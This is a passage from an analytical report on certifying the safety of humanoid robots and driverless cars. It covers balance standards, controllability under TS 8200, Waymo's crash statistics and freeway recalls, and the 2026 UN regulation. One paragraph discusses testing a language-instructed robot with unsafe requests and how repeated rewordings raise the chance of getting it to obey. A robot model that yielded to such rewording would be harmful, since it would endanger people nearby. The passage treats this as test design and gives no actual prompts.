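from the spot below the robot's centre of mass, where *v* is the speed the push gives it and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. With *h* at 0.9 metres, a nudge of 0.3 metres a second puts the point 9 centimetres away, probably still under the robot's foot, so it can recover without a step. A shove of 1.5 metres a second puts it 45 centimetres away. If a pallet is in that spot, the robot may fall even though every component works perfectly.

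For this reason, Prather and Keller conclude that SILs and performance levels are not enough for assessing balance. Failures per hour is a good measure for a relay, but whether a robot stays upright depends on the push, the floor and the load. They propose measuring success rates and adopting the approach of ISO 21448, a car standard that covers hazards arising without a malfunction. That seems right, although a 99% success rate means little unless the mix of pushes and floors is specified.

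Many safety standards also require that a stop not introduce new hazards. A humanoid may have to swing an arm or take a step to stop safely, and either movement could hit someone. The group therefore thinks that designers of such robots can only reduce the risk of instability and evaluate the risk that remains.

One way to reduce the risk from a fall is to keep people further away. In an illustration from the group, the robot is surrounded by a zone with a radius equal to its height, extended to allow for its motion. When somebody approaches the zone, the robot plants both feet and positions itself so that it would fall away from them. For an average humanoid, the basic radius is 1.63 metres. If the robot walks at 1 metre a second towards a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second, and needs a second to plant its feet, it has to react when the person is up to 2.6 metres outside that radius,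 or about 4.2 metres away. That is more than twice the distance for the fixed arm, and in a busy warehouse the robot would spend much of its day standing still. The group doesn't propose this as a rule, and a maker could shrink the zone by making the robot slower or shorter.

When the IEEE group reported in September 2025, no published standard test was specific to humanoids. The group proposed tests in which the robot stands while someone pushes it, walks over uneven ground, carries loads, handles objects, recovers from falls and interacts physically with a person. A year later, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reported the first international standard for walking robots, which covers their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests let a buyer compare robots, but the IEEE group cautions that nobody has proved that a robot that passes predefined tests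 will also do well in a real workplace.

### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

ISO 10218, ISO 13482 and the standard for driverless industrial trucks do not cover these machines, according to ISO's proposal *Robotics — Part 1*, so ISO is writing a safety standard for them. The draft applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels, whether or not they look human. This boundary is sensible because the danger comes from the need to balance.

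Progress on safety standards has been slow compared with the market. ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and by June 2026 was consulting its committee on the next version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The enquiry and approval stages come after that. A project to adopt the text in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, a year before the EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect. In October, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) still described the rules for unfenced humanoids as nowhere near ready. Researchers haven't filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

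Part 1 of the standard covers the robot, and a later part 2 will cover its integration into an application. Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so the maker of a walking robot for shops or homes would have to use ISO 13482 instead. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise the danger of overturning and refers them to tests for wheelchairs, which don't balance themselves or walk.

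### Taking control of a robot

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), deals with how a controller outside an AI system can intervene in it. It defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so a separate safety computer can qualify. The controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a function that receives signals.

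Consider a remote supervisor who takes over a humanoid:

1. The supervisor observes the robot's state from its internal parameters and visible behaviour.
2. Whoever had control releases the control points, and the supervisor takes them over. TS 8200 calls this a transfer of control.
3. The supervisor gives a command, such as "sit down".
4. The robot moves from its present state to the new one.

Each step in handing control to a person takes time, which TS 8200 counts as part of the cost. A person can therefore usefully take over when a robot is stuck in front of a door, but a robot that has started to fall needs an automatic controller.

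TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. This is strict for a walking robot, which is in an unsafe state if it can't tell whether the mat under its foot will slide, even if the mat holds. The document also uses "stable" for a state that stays the same over time, so a robot lying motionless on top of someone is stable but unsafe.

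Control in this sense protects people only if a safe state exists and the robot can reach it in time. In this invented example, the robot's safe state is sitting on the floor:

| State when somebody presses stop | What the robot must do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on both feet | Sit down | 2 seconds |
| In mid-stride | Finish the step, then sit down | 3 seconds, if the floor ahead is clear |
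| Lifting a patient out of bed | Put the patient back first | 20 seconds |
| Already falling | Limit the damage | No safe state within reach |

Certifiers could turn this into a requirement by setting a maximum time for each row. Testers would press stop at random moments, several hundred times per state, and count how often the robot took too long or fell. They could not test states missing from the table, and in an open environment the table will always be incomplete.

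### Instructions that nobody has assessed

A growing number of robots use a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. If such a robot can combine 40 actions with 200 objects and 50 places, people can give it 400,000 different instructions, which is more than any integrator can assess individually.

Someone might tell a kitchen robot to bring Grandma the pan from the stove. If the pan is full of hot oil, the task is dangerous even when the robot keeps its balance and touches her gently. Under ISO 10218, an integrator would have considered what the robot carries. Here the speaker has in effect designed a new application without any training or risk assessment. The IEEE group accepts that nobody can test every action, and wants stability measures that apply to any task, with a safe state the robot can fall back to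 in unproven situations. This could work for balance, because the physics of a fall is the same in every task, but it doesn't address hazards like the hot oil.

China has gone furthest in setting numerical standards for general-purpose humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect in April 2027, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. They also require a robot to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and 85% for soft or fragile ones. E Lei, one of the drafters, describes such figures as minimum requirements.

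A 90% success rate is a reasonable starting requirement for usefulness, but it is far too low for safety. A robot that picks up 500 cups a day could fail 50 times and still comply. A success rate is also the wrong measure of safety, because leaving a cup on the table and dropping it on a child each count as one failure.

A better trial would count dangerous outcomes separately. A laboratory could give the robot 300 ordinary tasks in rooms that weren't in its training data, then 300 unsafe requests, such as handing a knife to a small child. If the robot refuses all 300 unsafe requests, the testers can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than about 1 in 100 requests of the same kind. But people who want a robot to misbehave don't choose their words at random. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of working, a teenager who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting the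 robot to obey at least once.

Results like these could support a risk assessment under ISO 13482 or, for a factory robot, the part of ISO 25785-1 on reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the testers also interrupted the robot mid-task, they could use the results to verify controllability under TS 8200. The trial could not show that a protective stop reaches performance level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The stop should not depend on the policy in any case.

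Makers can instead limit the robot's speed and force with conventional supervision, as TR 5469 suggests, but a robot within those limits can still fail to detect that the oil is hot. A maker could also have the robot accept only a fixed list of assessed tasks. That would restore the known task that the standards rely on, but the robot would no longer be general-purpose.

### The case for starting behind a fence

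Agility argues that humanoids should start in factories, behind barriers, and move towards the public in stages. Factories have trained staff and fairly predictable layouts, so the company can check its assumptions there. Each stage supplies experience and evidence for the next. Agility expects to need much stronger evidence before its robots serve customers in shops or enter homes. It also thinks that demonstrations in which robots bump into people show that the robots' makers have neglected safety.

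Agility's newest model, Digit 5, has just reached the second stage. Unveiled in September 2026, it is designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers, because a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

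The staged approach is much better than starting in a living room, but evidence from one stage applies only partly to the next. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, which can show how often a motor fails or a robot trips. But earlier Digits had to work behind barriers that kept workers away, so those hours provide little evidence of how reliably Digit 5 detects a worker who bends down beside it.

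Even if all 65,000 hours had been among people and nobody had been hurt, they would show only that the injury rate was below about one per 21,700 hours, at 95% confidence. A warehouse with 150 robots working 16 hours a day would accumulate that many hours in nine days. Agility would need far more experience, or strong evidence of other kinds, to show that such a fleet is safe. The company wants makers to measure how often their safety AI fails and to keep monitoring it after deployment.

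The step from factory to home is larger still. Erikk Cass of iMerit, quoted by Koetsier, lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in the systems they need to learn from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in this view, but the difficulties Cass lists are hard to dispute.

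Certifiers should also ask whether the job needs legs. On a flat warehouse floor, a wide wheeled base removes most of the danger of falling and lets the protective stop work as existing standards assume. Legs are easier to justify where there are stairs, but the robot can also fall further there.

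## Waymo's driverless cars: what miles driven can show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has a much longer record than Agility's 65,000 robot-hours. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A certifier who cannot list every situation on the road might rely on a record like this instead. The record is strong evidence about ordinary injuries, but it is weak evidence about deaths and provides very little evidence about software or roads that contributed few of the miles.

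### How many miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives *N* miles without a death is then e<sup>−λ*N*</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ*N* is about 3. With a higher rate, a clean record would be an even less likely piece of luck. Testers who see no deaths in *N* miles can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

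3 ÷ *N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also why 300 trials of a robot without a failure support the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

In 2023, 1.26 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 238 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock popularized this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They used a rate of 1.09, which requires 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

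Waymo reported at the 170-million-mile mark that its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it can cover 238 million miles in about 14 months. But the cars drive those miles with paying passengers on roads shared with other people, so the RAND argument still holds for a certifier who has to decide before the cars go into service.

Each death raises the number of miles needed, as the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, shows:

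| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 5 | 834 million |
| 10 | 1.35 billion |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a criterion for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. It notes that earlier models used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small numbers.

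A modest improvement is much harder to prove. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, about 55 deaths would be expected with human drivers and about 44 with the safer fleet. Chance alone could easily raise or lower the count of 44 by ten, so a shorter test could not distinguish the fleet from human drivers.

California requires far fewer miles of testing: 50,000 at each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Even if nobody is hurt in 50,000 miles, the rule of three only puts the upper limit on the injury crash rate at 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The requirement makes sense as a minimum amount of experience, but meeting it doesn't prove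 statistically that a car is safe.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, but exclude freeways.

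| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The first row corresponds to about 183 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The last row's interval is wide because Waymo had only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is exactly right, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison.

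Several choices affect the human crash rate used for comparison. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the right human rate for comparison is 5, even if the citywide average is 3. The method does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages.

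Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that compared its own cars with the one-in-200 figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

The most debatable adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. This national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but without the adjustment the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The rows for airbags and serious injuries do not include this adjustment.

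The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, but only if something touched the Waymo. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a lamp post, neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones include the stopped car. Such cases are probably rare compared with the 183 injury crashes, but a certifier would want to see them because unexpected stops are a known weakness of automated vehicles.

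The comparison group is all drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right group for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents today, but a certifier could reasonably set a stricter standard, such as a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its collision avoidance tests. However, nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo's crash rate can't be compared with theirs.

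### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They classed 22% of 736 crashes as reportable, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

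TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Chance variation in the Waymo count alone gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% around the 68% reduction. The result also depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted twice as many for Waymo, the reduction would still be 37%, so reasonable disagreements about individual cases would not reverse it.

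The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own analysis gives a 90% reduction in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because Waymo's covers crashes with injuries, while IIHS's also includes property damage, and the two studies construct the human rate differently. Anyone putting a single percentage on a certificate would have to state which crashes it covers.

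The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers using insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on the research, so its value as a check comes more from using different data than from being independent.

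Nobody can repeat these studies for Waymo's competitors, because US companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. IIHS also considers its own method, in which people read every report, unsustainable as fleets grow. In-service reporting requirements like those in the 2026 UN regulation are therefore much more useful if they cover miles driven.

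### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, more than the 238 million the RAND test requires, but it passes only if no one died in that distance. With no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate of 1.26. With one death, the limit would be 1.75, and Waymo would fail. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but includes them among its roughly three crashes with serious injury or worse. At least one person has died in a crash that involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty robotaxi.

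Blaming Waymo for that death would be unfair, but the human rate also includes deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. The national figure is a poor comparison for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths.

Waymo's cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers on the streets they now use, but the evidence is indirect, and the count of deaths does not yet establish this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also makes fewer deaths likely, since the same crashes tend to cause both.

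### New software and new roads

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), said these changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller portions weakens the statistics, and that recent driving makes up most of the total.

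Both points are correct, but pooling miles from different software versions can hide a bad update. Suppose that in the last 4 million of the 271 million miles, a new version had injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers. It would have had about 15, compared with 3 for the old version over the same distance. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, although the cars on the road that week had lost their entire advantage over human drivers.

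For ordinary injuries, a certifier can solve this by looking at each version separately. If a version has three injury crashes in 4 million miles, or about a week of driving, its rate is below about 1.9 per million miles at 95% confidence, which is half the human rate. It takes about a month to detect reliably that an update has doubled the old rate of 0.67 per million. This is harder for serious injuries, because at the present rate there is one such crash every 90 million miles, or about every five months. By then the company may have replaced the software several times, and for both kinds of injury the evidence arrives only after the release.

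The same caution applies to a new city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injury crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but only the Los Angeles data show an improvement over human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without such a crash. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, it has driven 67 million miles without one, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

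Insurers have the same problem when a fleet expands, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* deals with how far they can apply its existing record to a new operational design domain. Actuaries use "credibility" to mean the weight they give to a customer's own experience, and they give the remaining weight to other information. This works well for an insurer because it can raise the premium next year if its first estimate is wrong, but a certifier cannot correct a mistake as easily.

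Waymo's comparison provides no direct evidence about freeways. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and still has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, so much of what the cars do well in a city hardly matters there. Freeways also have closed lanes, which drivers approach at 65 miles an hour.

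Waymo says that it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough before it goes out, and that it later checks the results against the crash record. It does not present the mileage as proof that a release is safe enough.

### The closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to respond to signs for a closed ramp, according to CBT News. Eight more incidents followed there on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars drove into a freeway construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide.

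In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems because the software could let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). From 16 June, Waymo installed software meant to detect and avoid such zones, which required no garage visit, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted that the new sixth-generation vans should not be affected. Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July.

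Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the problem came back, and Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic and drove briefly on the shoulder.

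On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the pattern had persisted despite the corrections made after May (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The DMV's restriction stays until the company shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

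Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including the sixth generation. Waymo had fixed one of the faults before it filed the notice, but Rivers wrote at the end of November that the other still had no remedy. For now, the cars stay off freeways.

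None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not affect the crash statistics. A fleet could have an excellent injury record and still drive into road works every few days. Eleven incidents without a collision are also too few to show that the behaviour is harmless. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a collision in almost one in four incidents. The people in a closed lane are often on foot, so California was right to act without waiting for a crash.

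Earlier recalls were similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Learner drivers study all of these situations, so they were foreseeable.

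### Checks that could have found the fault

Much of functional safety would have helped little, because the brakes and computers could meet every reliability target while the software steered a working car into a closed lane. ISO 21448 fits such a case better. After April, the closed lanes were no longer in its category of unknown hazardous situations, so engineers could test for them directly.

TR 5469's checks on test data are a good start. An assessor could ask whether the tests include closed ramps and lanes, and whether they vary the cone spacing, signs, lighting and position of the workers' vehicles.

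Tests on a closed track would then have had a good chance of revealing the fault. Suppose the fleet passed 50 freeway closures a night that autumn (an invented figure). Eleven incidents in 40 nights would mean that it got about 1 closure in 180 wrong. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 300 trials is 81%. A test team could run those trials in a few weeks, whereas learning anything about deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. But the calculation works only if the closures on the track resemble those on the road. If the team always set out its cones in the same neat row, the car could pass all 300 trials without revealing the fault.

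ISO/IEC 42001 would have become relevant later. It requires a company to review whether its corrections work, so an auditor could have asked how Waymo knew that the June update had solved the problem. But surveillance audits happen once a year, so the auditor might well have arrived after November. ISO/PAS 8800 has a better mechanism in its clauses on road data and re-evaluation of the assurance argument. The first closed-lane incident in October contradicted a claim on which the return to freeways depended, so it could have triggered a new review immediately.

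Conventional supervision could also protect workers when the car's perception fails. If road authorities sent every planned closure to the fleet, ordinary software could block those lanes without recognising a cone. California already has a similar measure for emergencies. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local officials can declare a temporary zone that autonomous vehicles must not enter. Such measures would not help with an unplanned closure or a police car slowing traffic until someone had entered it into a system.

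Certifiers need to test the fallback as well. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then performed its intended fallback after a collision, pulling over, and dragged her about 6 metres because it had not detected that she was underneath. Pulling over is safer than blocking a lane after most collisions, but here the safe response was to stay still. Cruise lost its permits both to carry passengers and to test without a driver, as the California State Assembly notes. A test of the fallback that covered only damaged cars would have missed this case.

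Outside audits of Waymo's safety programme cover less than the name suggests. Waymo reports that an independent auditor examined its remote assistance, in which staff respond to a car's queries about unusual situations, and found that it conforms to industry best practice. That audit is useful because the cars depend on these staff more than an empty driver's seat implies. But if a car fails to recognise a closure, nothing prompts it to request help. Waymo also refers to independent analysis of its release process through the safety case, but its safety page doesn't name an outside assessor. An outside assessor would have been most useful in July 2026, before the cars returned to freeways, when it could have asked to see the closure tests for the new software.

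## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the first global requirements for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They apply to any system that does all the driving within its operational design domain, including Level 3 systems that can hand control back to a person. Under the regulation, a carmaker would first have to convince a public authority that its vehicle is safe. The authority examines the maker's organisation, tests and written safety argument, but has very few fixed pass marks to apply. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no federal approval for the software its cars used when they returned to freeways in July 2026.

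### Two routes to market

The Forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content, because countries let vehicles onto their markets in different ways.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Most members use type approval, in which an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A carmaker could get approval in Germany and sell the same car in Japan. National traffic law still determines where the car may drive itself and who may run a taxi service with it.

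Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It doesn't give anyone permission to sell a car. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin writing all or part of the GTR into national law, or to notify the Forum in writing why it can't. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write it into law. American makers would then continue to certify their own cars. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones. China is writing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements than the GTR's for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated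 driving systems* (2026).

No. 185 is not yet in force. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to treaty members on 30 July gives them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Mutual recognition makes the approving authority's competence very important. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that merely accept an approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they applied only to the country that grants it, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This is logical because the accepting country doesn't assess anything, but it means that the safety of that country's pedestrians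 depends on a foreign authority's work.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so a delivery robot on a pavement would need different rules.

### A competent and careful human driver

A system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The UN rules do not quantify this standard. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats it as a general comparison and would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept. A manufacturer could model a reference driver, describe how such a driver behaves, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better.

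The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated system compares well. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A reference driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared hits the child at 37 kilometres an hour. An automated system that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard hits the child at 11 kilometres an hour, so it does better than this driver. But a careful driver who had seen a school sign might have slowed to 30 kilometres an hour, and would then stop after about 13 metres, before reaching the child.

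The first reference driver is competent at emergency braking, and the second is also careful. An authority therefore has to examine how the maker chose its reference driver before looking at any results. Crash statistics are not enough to establish whether a system drives as well as a competent and careful human, because the human drivers in comparisons such as Waymo's include drunk and exhausted ones.

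The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported adoption of the GTR but objected to this standard in the January draft because the draft neither defined the human baseline nor specified how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. It preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk for now. The criticism is fair, but the alternative has the same weakness, because nobody has quantified "unreasonable" either.

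Some of the draft's other requirements are more definite, such as the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this unachievable because something can block a sensor and other people behave unpredictably. A proposal from the engineering association SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make the rule more workable during approval. If the system were involved in a collision during the maker's road tests or the authority's tests, the maker would have to analyse the cause. If the system contributed, the maker would also have to show how it had fixed the problem before receiving approval.

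The draft also requires the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance objected that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. But the rule directly addresses the 2023 Cruise accident, in which the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over. A general duty to drive carefully would have relied on the manufacturer to anticipate that case.

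### From application to approval

An assessment begins with the manufacturer's safety management system, the responsibilities and procedures it uses to control safety from design until the last vehicle is retired. Auditors check how the company identifies risks, passes safety requirements to suppliers and handles problems once vehicles are in use. Much of this resembles an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, but a manufacturer that passes must still provide evidence about the vehicle itself. According to the Alliance, the January draft of the GTR did not specify how often auditors must return or make clear what qualifications they need.

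The maker then has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A simulator can repeat one crossing with thousands of small changes, and a track lets engineers move a dummy into the path of a real car. Only on public roads does the team meet situations it didn't think of. The authority assesses whether each test environment is suitable for the conclusions the maker draws from it.

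Makers put all of this into the safety case, where they describe the system, explain the safety concept and argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations. An annex helps makers by listing the behaviour of other road users. It describes animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). When the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the formal definition of road users, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how many situations are enough, which leaves makers with "an infinite test space".

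An independent reviewer must review the safety case, but the draft left open whether that reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wants to allow this, provided the reviewer is organisationally separate from the developers, as under ISO 26262. An internal reviewer is easier to find and already knows the system, but provides a weaker check because they share an employer and a launch date with the developers.

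Finally, the authority can run its own confirmatory tests on a track or a public road. Under the draft GTR, these tests are "at the option of the Contracting Party", so one country might test a car for weeks while another only reviews documents about it. If authorities have the same freedom under No. 185, a maker could apply in the country that tests least and sell in all the others. Mandatory confirmatory tests would be a better rule, even if each authority chose the details.

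Many carmakers will buy their driving system from a specialist. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom and its approval agency discussed approving such systems as separate units, so that the supplier would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every car model. The paper warns that supplier and carmaker might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests validating the system in the vehicle even after separate approval. This seems essential, because a heavy van running the same software will take longer to stop than a small car.

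### When simulation counts as evidence

Suppose a simulated car brakes for a pedestrian and stops after 22 metres, 1.5 metres short of her. If the real car needs 10% more distance, it travels 24.2 metres and hits her. A million simulated successes with the same error would be misleading. The maker therefore has to compare the simulator with real tests and find the conditions in which their results differ, because a simulator tuned on dry asphalt may be useless for wet leaves.

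The GTR requires makers to show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. The January draft also requires the qualifications of individual staff who work with the tools. The Alliance calls this far too prescriptive and wants authorities to judge the simulator's outputs instead. Authorities can do that when a track test can confirm the outputs, but some situations are too dangerous or rare to stage. In those cases there may be no real result to compare them with, and an assessor has to rely more on how the simulator was made and who made it.

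A new ISO document gives assessors a common method. ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Qualification of virtual test environments*, came out on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue entry from ISO (2026), and its developers announced it on 5 November. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the project. It qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*:

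- how well the environment performs, for example whether simulated braking matches the track;
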